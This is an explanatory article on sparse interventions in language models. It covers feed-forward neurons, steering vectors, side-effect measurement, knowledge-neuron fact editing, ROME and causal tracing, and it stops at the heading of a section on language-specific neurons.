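# Sparse interventions on language models: choosing a few neurons, hidden-state dimensions or logits to change while the rest of the behaviour survives

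## Neurons, hidden states, logits and what it means to change only a few

A sparse intervention on a language model is a deliberate change to a small part of the model's internal computation: some neurons, some numbers in a hidden state, or the output scores at some tokens. Researchers use these interventions to change one behaviour, such as the language of the answers or the refusal of harmful requests, while keeping everything else the model does the same. Prompting and fine-tuning are older approaches with similar aims. Prompting changes only the model's input. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples; in its plain form, it adjusts all the weights at once and doesn't show which adjustments mattered. For a sparse intervention, researchers first need a claim about which part of the network produces the behaviour, so the subject belongs to interpretability (the study of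 how trained networks compute their outputs) as much as to engineering.

In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey with a collection of more than 200 papers, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the work into two steps, first locating the responsible components and then steering them. They also concede that the field has no agreed benchmark for locating components, so it is hard to show that the ones a method picks are the causally best ones. In practice, researchers judge a method by what happens when someone changes the components it picked.

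### One token on its way through the network

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". For each token, the model looks up a vector in a learned table. This vector is the token's first hidden state, and every layer updates it. Each coordinate of the hidden state is called a dimension. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) worked with three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with 28 to 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions.

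A layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, and both add their output to the hidden state $x$ instead of replacing it. Without the normalisation steps, which Zhang and colleagues also omit, the update is

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

The final hidden state is therefore the first one plus the outputs of all the blocks. Removing one of these terms leaves the others unchanged until a later block takes the altered sum as input and computes a different output.

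Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For the token "is", each head computes a weight for every token so far, perhaps a large one for "France". It then uses these weights to average vectors that it computes from those tokens' hidden states. The average is a short vector, with 128 or 256 numbers in the models of Ernst and colleagues, and each number is an attention-head neuron. A projection matrix then expands this vector to the width of the hidden state, and the block adds up the results from all its heads.

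The feed-forward block treats each token separately. In the original transformer it multiplied the hidden state by one matrix, set the negative results to zero and multiplied by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first step with a product of two projections. One of his variants, SwiGLU, later went into the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. With the names now usual for its three weight matrices, it reads

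$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}.$$

The sign $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and $\text{SiLU}(u) = u/(1+e^{-u})$ is a smooth function that stays near $u$ for large positive inputs and near zero for large negative ones. The expression in the large brackets is the intermediate activation. It is longer than the hidden state (2,048 entries against 768 in Shazeer's experiments), and each entry is a neuron.

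For neuron $j$, let $g_j$ and $u_j$ be the $j$-th columns of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $d_j$ the $j$-th row of $W_{\text{down}}$. Then

$$a_j = \text{SiLU}(x\cdot g_j)\,(x\cdot u_j), \qquad \text{FFN}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, d_j.$$

Suppose the gate projection is 2 and the up projection is 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3, and the neuron adds 5.3 times the vector $d_j$ to the hidden state. If the gate projection were −6 instead, the activation would be about −0.04 and the neuron would add almost nothing. Because the entries of $d_j$ are generally all non-zero, changing one neuron shifts every dimension of the hidden state, but only along the direction of $d_j$.

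A neuron in this design need not represent anything a person would recognise. Shazeer tested the variants because they might improve prediction, and several did. He credited "divine benevolence" for their success and offered no other explanation.

After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state of the last token by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. The results are the logits $z_i$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

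$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The model draws a token from this distribution, or simply takes the likeliest, appends it to the text and computes the next one.

### The operations

A researcher can step in at any of these points, and the repertoire is small. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) has a formula that covers several operations at once:

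$$\hat h = (1-m)\odot h + m \odot b.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 at the coordinates the researcher wants to change and 0 elsewhere, and $b$ holds the replacement values. Setting $b$ to zero deactivates the selected units. Setting it to their average removes only their variation across inputs, and setting it to values from another run patches them. That paper counted an intervention as sparse if it changed a small fixed share of the units, "e.g., 1-5%".

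| Operation | Effect on an activation $a$ | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero (deactivation) | $a \to 0$ | For a feed-forward neuron, zeroing its row of $W_{\text{down}}$ does the same permanently |
| Set to the mean | $a \to$ average over reference text | Keeps the neuron's constant contribution |
| Scale | $a \to \alpha a$ | Amplifies if $\alpha > 1$, weakens if $0 < \alpha < 1$ |
| Add | $a \to a + \delta$ | Also affects a neuron that is silent on the current input |
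| Patch | $a \to a'$ | $a'$ comes from another input or another model |
| Retrain the chosen weights | $w \to w - \eta\nabla L$ | $L$ is a training loss and $\eta$ the step size; all other weights stay frozen |

The choice between setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its mean matters. If a neuron's activation stays near 3 on all text, setting it to zero shifts every hidden state by roughly the same amount, away from the values that later layers normally receive. Some of the resulting damage has nothing to do with the information the neuron carried.

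Researchers choose which units to change by ranking the candidates with a selection score and taking those at the top. The score may be the size of the activation on relevant text, or the measured effect of zeroing or patching each unit in turn. Measuring effects gives direct causal evidence, but the computation required grows with the number of units. A faster method multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to the activation by the planned change, which estimates the effects of many units in a single backward pass. This estimate is linear and can be wrong. When Ernst and colleagues tested the highest-ranked attention-head neurons for an English-to-French task one by one, some neurons lowered the logit of the correct word.

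### The dense baseline

Most of the sparse methods define themselves against the steering vector, a fixed direction that a researcher adds to the hidden state during generation. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write it as

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector at length one, $\alpha$ the strength, and $\bar n$ a constant that makes strengths comparable between layers. To obtain $v$, they contrast prompts that express a behaviour with prompts that suppress it and take the difference between the average activations. They then add $v$ at one layer, the 16th of 34 in the small open model Gemma-3-4B, at every token of the prompt and of the answer.

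This takes little compute, needs no training and often works. It is also dense, because it changes practically all dimensions of the hidden state at all positions. Ernst and colleagues object that such an intervention alters thousands of neurons at once, so researchers must still work out which ones are relevant. Another objection is side effects, since a direction that makes answers more concise may change much else about them.

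### Few units, few positions, few words

The word "sparse" covers three restrictions in this literature, and a method that satisfies one of them can be dense in the others.

An intervention can be sparse in the number of units it changes. Ernst and colleagues switch on a task, such as translating a word into French, by adding values to between 1 and 64 attention-head neurons. Gemma 3 (4B) has about 70,000 such neurons (34 layers with 8 heads of 256 coordinates each), so 64 of them are 0.09 percent, far below the 1 to 5 percent of 2021.

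An intervention can be sparse over token positions. *Nudging* (2024) compared models token by token before and after alignment training, the stage that makes a raw text predictor follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It marked the positions where the aligned model's first choice was not among the base model's top three. The base model gave its own top token a probability under one half at only 11 percent of all positions, yet these included over 80 percent of the marked ones. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, accordingly correct the output only where the model is uncertain, which in their experiments meant 20 to 80 percent of the tokens. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, skip correction at about half of the steps, using a criterion that includes the certainty of the small model that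 does the correcting.

An intervention can also be sparse over vocabulary entries. At the positions they select, Hu and colleagues reweight only the $k$ tokens that the base model ranks highest, using a second network's estimates of how good the continuation would be after each.

None of these restrictions keeps the effects local. Changing one neuron shifts the whole hidden state. A different token becomes part of the input for every later position, so one different word near the start, such as "Sure" instead of "Sorry", can determine what the rest of the answer is about.

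### Why a small edit can have a large effect

Three quantities describe what an intervention does to the model's probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution $P$ is spread:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for a vocabulary of three words give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The entropy is 0.83 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and the maximum is 1.10, when all three words are equally likely. Hu and colleagues use entropy, computed over the whole vocabulary, as the measure of uncertainty for choosing positions.

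The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a changed distribution $Q$ lies from the original $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

It is zero if the two are equal, and it generally gives a different value when $P$ and $Q$ trade places.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts an actual text $x_1,\dots,x_T$:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

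A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts the next token as well, on average, as one that spreads its probability evenly over ten candidates that include the correct token.

Adding 3 to only the second of the three logits changes the probabilities to 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02. A different word becomes the most likely, and the KL divergence from the original is about 1.00 nat. A dense edit that instead adds 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 to the three logits changes all of them, but the divergence is only about 0.003 nat. The number of changed entries doesn't measure how large the changes are or how sensitive the output is to them.

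The same holds inside the network. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering at increasing numbers of layers. When the strength per layer was fixed, the perplexity of the generated text rose steeply from three layers on for the stronger selection methods. When the strength per layer was reduced to keep the total roughly constant, perplexity stayed flat at any number of layers.

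The extreme case comes from *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which searched 21 models for the smallest set of units whose removal ruins the model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, zeroing five units raised the perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.88 to 1.48 million. Guessing uniformly over the model's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 entries would do better, with a perplexity of about 128,000. The paper calls these units neurons, but most are outputs of the down-projection, which are coordinates of the vector that the feed-forward block adds to the hidden state. Masking units in the gate- and up-projections, which are much closer to neurons as defined by the formula above, did less damage. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, masking the ten highest-ranked of these units raised perplexity from 13.5 to 16.5, and masking a thousand raised it to 498.

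A method that ranks units one at a time can miss their combined effect. In the experiment, removing four units from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct caused collapse, raising perplexity from 17.9 to 1.6 million. Removing any one of the four raised it to at most 18.5, and removing any three to at most 24.9. Fragility also differs greatly between models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct needed 45 units, and its perplexity then reached only 101.

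### Measuring what else changed

A side effect is any measured change outside the target behaviour, so the side effects a paper reports depend on which measurements it includes. Four kinds of measurement are common.

Output drift is the KL divergence between the output distributions of the original and changed models, measured at each token. It works best on ordinary text unrelated to the target behaviour, because KL divergence doesn't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. Averaging over a long answer can also mislead, because it dilutes a short peak. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that the divergence between steered and original models was largest in the first few generated tokens and stable soon after.

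Perplexity is used in two ways that are easy to confuse. Qin and colleagues measure the changed model's perplexity on a fixed text, which tests whether it can still model language. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead uses the unsteered model to score text that the steered model wrote, and counts the text as natural if the unsteered model gives it high probability. The second method can penalise a successful intervention. If the intervention was meant to produce French answers where the original model would have given English ones, good French will have high perplexity and be mistaken for damage.

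Benchmark scores measure whether the model has kept its knowledge and abilities. They are easy to compare but can miss other changes in behaviour. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports "virtually unchanged" scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and TriviaQA, a trivia test, while jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, succeeded more often against the steered models. "Virtually unchanged" is a little generous, because the largest changes in the paper's table are 8.5 and 12.3 points. Still, someone who looked only at the typical benchmark result would have judged the intervention harmless.

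The most informative measurement, and the one that takes the most work, is performance on many other tasks or behaviours. Ong and colleagues steered each of about 50 behaviours in three open models and had another language model rate the answers on 67 behaviours, on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering each behaviour significantly shifted roughly 22 to 33 others. The median significant shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points between the weakest steering and the strongest that still left the text intact. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64 percent of the variance in these shifts. The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

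Ong and colleagues also added random directions, which moved the ratings by only about 0.007 points. The equivalent for sparse methods is the random-neuron control, which applies the same operation to the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If these do as well as the selected neurons, the selection score has contributed nothing and the effect comes from disturbing the network in general. Qin and colleagues ran such a comparison on three models of about 70 billion parameters. Masking up to 1,000 random units raised perplexity gradually, averaged over ten draws, while masking between three and seven selected units was enough to cause collapse.

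A method can pass the random-neuron control without having found anything specific. If someone presented those few critical units as "toxicity neurons", they would very probably pass, because zeroing them would end all toxic output and zeroing random units would not. But after zeroing the critical units, Qin and colleagues found that the three large models scored zero on all seven benchmarks, from mathematics to instruction following. The control shows that it matters which neurons are changed, but only the side effects can show whether those neurons are specific to the target behaviour. A stricter control would draw its random neurons from the same layers and choose ones with similarly large activations.

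### Is the neuron the right unit?

Superposition is one theoretical reason for doubt. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it stores them as directions that are nearly at right angles, an account that Zhang and colleagues take from Elhage and colleagues (2022). A single neuron then takes part in several unrelated features, so deactivating it to suppress one disturbs the others.

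Sparse autoencoders are the usual remedy. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Training minimises $\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of $a$ at or near zero. The dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times as large as the hidden state, and each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.

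Turning up one feature changes a single entry of the dictionary but a large number of neurons, because a feature's direction generally has non-zero entries in most coordinates. Ernst and colleagues therefore count feature steering among the dense methods and look for their sparse sets among the neurons themselves.

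## Knowledge neurons: editing one fact, and whether locating it helps

Much of the work on editing chosen neurons grew out of *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that a language model expresses a fact such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin" through a handful of feed-forward neurons, and that a researcher who finds them can weaken, strengthen or replace the fact. The experiments used BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks in a sentence instead of continuing it. Each layer's feed-forward block has the older design without a gate and contains 3,072 neurons, so there are 36,864 candidates in total.

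They built on Geva and colleagues (2021), who had compared the feed-forward block to a lookup memory. In this comparison, a neuron's input weights are the key, which the hidden state has to match, and its output vector $d_j$ is the value. If facts are stored in such a memory, someone should be able to find the entry for Dublin and overwrite it.

### Scoring the neurons

Let $P(v)$ be the probability that BERT assigns to the correct answer when neuron $j$ has the value $v$ at the blank, and let $\bar a_j$ be the neuron's actual activation on the prompt. The selection score is

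$$\text{Attr}(j) = \bar a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_j)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar a_j}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\big(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar a_j\big)}{\partial a_j}.$$

This is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) developed to attribute a network's output to its inputs. The activation grows from zero to its actual value in $m = 20$ steps, and the sum of the gradients along the way estimates how much probability the neuron contributes.

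Some later methods score a neuron using a single gradient at its actual activation, which takes less compute but can miss an important neuron if the probability has already levelled off. Suppose $P(v) = 1/(1+e^{4-2v})$ and the neuron's activation is 4. The gradient there is only 0.035, so gradient times activation gives 0.14. But zeroing the neuron would lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.02, a loss of 0.96, and the 20-step sum also comes to 0.96.

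The agreement is expected because the integral, as defined above, equals $P(\bar a_j) - P(0)$, the probability lost by zeroing this one neuron. In practice, the score probably measures that loss less directly. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. Varying each neuron separately would have required about 6.6 million gradient evaluations in that time, so they presumably scaled many neurons together. The scores then add up to the effect of zeroing the whole group, and a neuron's share of that total can differ from the effect of zeroing it alone.

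A neuron can also score highly because of a prompt's wording rather than the fact it expresses. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues used ParaRel, a dataset that phrases each fact in different ways, using about nine templates for each of 34 relations such as "capital" or "occupation". For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only neurons that appeared in more than 70 percent of a fact's prompts, and adjusted this threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons for the relation was between two and five.

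The search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That number depends largely on the procedure's settings, so it isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, repeated the search with the threshold fixed at 70 percent. Facts about a person's field of work then had 0.17 neurons on average, so most had none, while facts about the instrument a musician plays had 10.5.

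### Suppressing, amplifying and rewriting

Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. These changes are relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the correct answer may well still be the most probable. When Dai and colleagues instead selected neurons by activation alone, with the same filter, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5 percent.

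The neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts from different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, compared with 1.92 when neurons were selected by their activation. The selected neurons had a mean activation of 0.485 on web sentences that contained both the subject and object of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and close to zero on random sentences. The neurons for the Ireland and Dublin fact responded strongly to a sentence about "the capital and largest city of Ireland" but not to one that praised a visit to Dublin.

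To replace a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the output vectors of its neurons. With $t$ and $t'$ as the word embeddings of the old and the new answer, the edit was

$$d_j \leftarrow d_j - t + 8\,t'.$$

Dai and colleagues drew ten facts from each relation and chose a new answer of the same type for each (another city for a city). They then edited about four neurons per fact, excluding neurons shared by many facts of the same relation. BERT's answer changed in 48.5 percent of cases, and the chosen answer became its top prediction in 34.4 percent. Editing the same number of random neurons gave rates of 4.7 and 0 percent. They judged that the edit did little harm to other facts.

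The random-neuron control is weaker than it looks because the edit changes the hidden state by $a_j(8t' - t)$, which is zero if the neuron is inactive on the prompt, as a random neuron often will be. The neurons with the highest activations would be a stricter control. Editing them might install the new fact just as well, but their mean activation was above 2.2 on every kind of text, so the new answer would probably appear on unrelated prompts too. The attribution score may help mostly by avoiding neurons that are active on all kinds of text, but Dai and colleagues didn't compare the two ways of choosing neurons for fact edits.

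They also tried to erase whole relations that could reveal personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that occurred most often among its facts and set those neurons' output vectors to zero.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on its own facts | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+107%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+37%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4%) |
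| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4%) |
| Work location | 58 → 140 (+141%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10%) |

The columns differ clearly, but "erased" overstates the effect. Perplexity on citizenship rose from 28 to 38, so BERT still predicted the answer fairly well. Its predictions for birthplaces and occupations were already spread widely before the edit. The table reports side effects only on other facts in the same fill-in format, and the experiment has no random-neuron control.

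One commenter raised similar objections to the first version in a forum discussion also titled *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, pointing out that it contained just three examples of replaced facts and no success rate. The later version added the 34.4 percent success rate. The commenter also saw no evidence that the neurons "don't do a bunch of other stuff", and the later version gives evidence only about the effect on other facts.

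### Is the place that holds a fact the best place to edit it?

Early studies often concluded that a fact was stored in a component because editing that component changed the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) object in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that such an experiment doesn't test whether the same edit would have worked elsewhere in the model.

They examined ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues (2022). ROME adds a rank-one matrix to $W_{\text{down}}$ in a single layer, which shifts the output vectors of that layer's neurons by different amounts in one common direction. It is sparse in layers but dense in neurons. Meng and colleagues had chosen the layer by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, so that the model lost the answer, and then restored the original activations at one place to see how much of the answer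 came back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{noised}}}.$$

For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, and restoring the right activations brought much of it back. On average over many facts, tracing pointed to the early and middle layers, and ROME edits layer 6 of 28 by default in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

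Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts instead of averages. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine layers. They measured edit success as the rise in the new answer's probability relative to the largest possible rise. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the usual editing range, such as in layers 16 to 20. If location mattered, edits at layer 6 should work best on facts stored around layer 6, but the correlation between tracing effect and edit success there was −0.13, and it was near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

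ROME achieved over 96 percent of the possible rise at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for a fact's location to explain. The experiments with other goals and methods are therefore stronger evidence. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the goals were to make the model answer "Sweden" (error injection), to make it give the answer it had produced under noise (tracing reversal), to lower the probability of "Spain" (erasure), to raise it (amplification), and to get "Spain" even with the noise in place (forcing). Hase and colleagues pursued each goal with ROME, with its multi-layer relative MEMIT, and with constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. The table gives the percentage of variance in edit success explained by a regression on layer alone, and by one on both layer and tracing effect.

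| Goal | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Inject an error | 94.7 → 94.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 → 31.0 | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Erasure | 85.7 → 85.8 | 69.8 → 70.0 |
| Amplification | 88.0 → 88.0 | 42.4 → 43.6 |
| Forcing | 42.2 → 42.5 | 63.4 → 66.6 |

Success varied much more in several of these settings, but tracing still added at most 3.2 points. That maximum occurred with forcing, the goal most similar to tracing. The pattern held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. It also held when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing the outputs of five feed-forward blocks at a time, which is closer to what Dai and colleagues' score measures.

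Their tentative explanation is that every block adds to the same hidden state, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. Many layers could then store a fact, even though only some happen to. They admit that swapping layers arbitrarily ruins a transformer, so it should matter where information enters. They still see some use in tracing, which helped identify the token at which to edit, the last one of the subject. On their reading, tracing shows where the model carries information, which is a separate question from where an edit works best.

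The experiment compares whole layers, in two models of at most 6 billion parameters and on short English prompts. It doesn't test whether the choice of neurons within a layer matters, and Dai and colleagues' results suggest that it does. But it does remove one argument for knowledge neurons, because its results mean that a successful edit to certain neurons doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

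### Facts or word patterns

Niu and colleagues tested the thesis in a different way, by running the search on grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". If the search finds neurons for facts because facts are stored in them, it shouldn't work equally well for something that isn't a fact.

In BERT the search led to two neurons. One, in the tenth layer, came up in every determiner–noun combination with "these" or "those". The other, in the eleventh, came up in 93 percent of the combinations with "this" and 75 percent of those with "that". Neither appeared for the opposite number. Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely, including words that had played no part in the search, such as "several" and "both". By the measures in the paper, grammar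 was about as localised as facts. One of these measures compares the score patterns $s_i$ of $n$ prompts. Scale each to length one, stack them into a matrix and take its largest singular value $\sigma_1$; then

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

is 1 if all patterns point the same way and 0 if they are all at right angles. Several tests of determiner–noun agreement gave 0.55 to 0.67, and a selection of factual relations gave 0.26 to 0.68.

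The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but can also stand before a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons follow how often words occur together, not the grammatical rule. They use the term "token expression patterns" instead of "knowledge".

Their more practical finding is that editing the neurons changed probabilities substantially but seldom changed which word BERT preferred. The probabilities of the four determiners changed by factors of roughly two to four, yet BERT still preferred the grammatical word in 94.8 percent of cases, down from 100. The drops in three similar tests were between 2.0 and 2.7 points. For facts, they cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who applied knowledge-neuron edits to other models and measured how often the model gave the new answer. The rate ranged from 47.9 percent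 in T5-XL to 1.7 percent in GPT-J, both on CounterFact, the dataset that Hase and colleagues also used.

ROME, by contrast, installed the new answer in over 96 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL and in all cases in LLaMA-2 7B, so Niu and colleagues tested whether the edits also changed related answers. For example, after changing Anaxagoras's field of work from philosophy to linguistics, they checked whether the model also called him a linguist. Edits carried over to such rewordings 52 percent of the time in GPT-2 XL and 58 percent in LLaMA-2. After changing a country's capital, they also asked which country the new city was the capital of, and the edits carried over 24 to 25 percent of the time in GPT-2 XL and 33 to 34 percent in LLaMA-2. With Canada's capital changed to Rome, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

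The capital test is rather severe, because the edit didn't remove the fact that Rome is Italy's capital, and a model with both facts could reasonably name either country. The failures on reworded prompts are harder to explain away. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". An edit that depends on the exact word is of limited use, whether or not what it changed counts as knowledge, which is partly a matter of definition.

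Niu and colleagues accept Hase and colleagues' tracing results but reject the broader suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help to change its behaviour. They argue that the understanding was too narrow because it covered only the feed-forward weights and left out attention and the circuit as a whole. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Knowledge Localization*, that it may be too rigid to assume that a few neurons store each fact.

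### Longer answers and larger models

Dai and colleagues' method needs a one-word answer, and they had tried it only on BERT. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, adapted it to models such as Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each. They turn a question with a long answer into a multiple-choice question and have the model reply with only a letter, so the probability of one token can represent the whole answer. They repeat the question with several prompt templates and shuffled options so that no letter has an advantage.

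Llama's neurons have a gate, and the integral runs over the up-projection $x\cdot u_j$ with the gate held fixed. Scaling this factor down scales the neuron's activation by the same amount, so the score is still Dai and colleagues' score. What is new is a correction for neurons that score highly on everything. With $C$ as the collection of high-scoring sets, one per question, a neuron's final score is

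$$\text{naica}(j) = \text{na}(j)\times \log\frac{|C|}{|\{c \in C : j \in c\}| + 1},$$

where $\text{na}(j)$ is its attribution summed over the templates and normalised. Search engines use a similar weighting to discount words that occur in every document. Among 552 questions, a neuron in 10 sets keeps a factor of 3.9, and one in 300 sets a factor of 0.6. The method then also drops "common neurons", which appear in more than a fixed percentage of the sets and mostly express option letters, punctuation or words like "and".

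This left about 13 neurons per question for 552 school questions in six subjects, and about 15 for 600 factual questions in six languages. Chen and colleagues then amplified or suppressed these neurons and divided the average change on related questions by the average change on unrelated ones, so a ratio of 1 means the edit affected both equally. In the school subjects, choosing neurons by Dai and colleagues' score in the multiple-choice format gave a ratio of 1.0 for both amplifying and suppressing, no better than choosing them by activation. The full method gave 4.4 for amplifying and 5.6 for suppressing. Across languages, it raised the ratios from 6.7 and 1.8 to 41.2 and 36.0. Much of the gain came from dropping the common neurons. With these left in, the ratios in the school subjects were 2.8 and 1.8.

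So the older score had apparently found neurons for answering multiple-choice questions in general. This fits Niu and colleagues' argument, as does the distribution over layers. The common neurons were mostly in Llama's top layer and the subject-specific ones in the middle, whereas Dai and colleagues had found most of BERT's knowledge neurons near the top. The two models differ too much for a firm conclusion, but some of the BERT neurons may have had more to do with producing a word than with the fact behind it.

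A ratio also doesn't show the absolute size of the effect. It can be large because the related questions changed a lot or because the unrelated ones hardly changed, and amplifying random neurons gave a ratio of 2.0 in the language test. The ratios are based on the probability of a letter, so they can't show that a long free-text answer would change in the same way.

### From a score to the effect of an intervention

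A recent paper treats the gap between score and effect in general terms, though for features of sparse autoencoders. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, note that researchers usually choose features by how their activations vary with a behaviour across prompts, and then use them to intervene. They define the quantity that matters for an intervention as its first-order effect,

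$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big],$$

where $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ the planned change to it and $F$ the output, such as the log-probability of the answer.

They prove that observational scores, which depend only on recorded activations and outputs, do not in general determine this effect, or even its sign. For example, suppose two neurons have the same value on every prompt, but the output depends on only one of them. Both correlate perfectly with the output, so recorded data cannot distinguish them, but the output changes only when the neuron it depends on is zeroed.

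Guo and colleagues split the error in a linear probe's predictions into three parts. The probe is a regression of the output on a feature's activation. First, the slope across prompts can differ from the model's local sensitivity. Second, the feature can vary together with other activations that the intervention does not change. Third, the size of the change and the model's sensitivity to it can vary together from prompt to prompt, as they may when someone zeroes a feature that rarely fires.

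In tests on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the gradient gave the correct sign for 91 to 97 percent of the single-feature removals that had any effect, against 17 to 35 percent for the probe. The probe does worse than chance, presumably because it reads only the last token and so predicts no change for features that are active elsewhere. In one example, chosen after the fact, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the highest observational score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

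The proof also applies to neurons, because it doesn't require the directions to come from a sparse autoencoder. Zeroing neuron $j$ changes the hidden state by $-a_j d_j$, which is a $\Delta$ like any other. The proof therefore covers every neuron score that depends only on activations, such as how often or how strongly a neuron fires. Guo and colleagues didn't test neurons, so the measured percentages don't extend to them. However, Dai and colleagues had seen the same kind of gap in BERT between neurons chosen by attribution and neurons chosen by activation.

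Attribution scores with gradients fall outside the proof, because a gradient directly measures the model's response to a change. Each score still applies only to one particular change and one output, and a neuron with a large score can even push the output in the wrong direction, as some of Ernst and colleagues' attention-head neurons did. Causal tracing also intervenes on the model, but it failed to predict where ROME would work, because restoring an old answer is a different intervention from writing in a new one. Dai and colleagues' fact edits have the same mismatch, since the team ranked neurons by their contribution to the old answer and then used those neurons to write in another. A score like Guo and colleagues' would multiply the gradient of the new answer's log-probability by the planned change, $a_j(8t' - t)$, but the factor of 8 may make that change too large for a linear estimate.

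## Language-specific neurons: selection by how often a neuron fires

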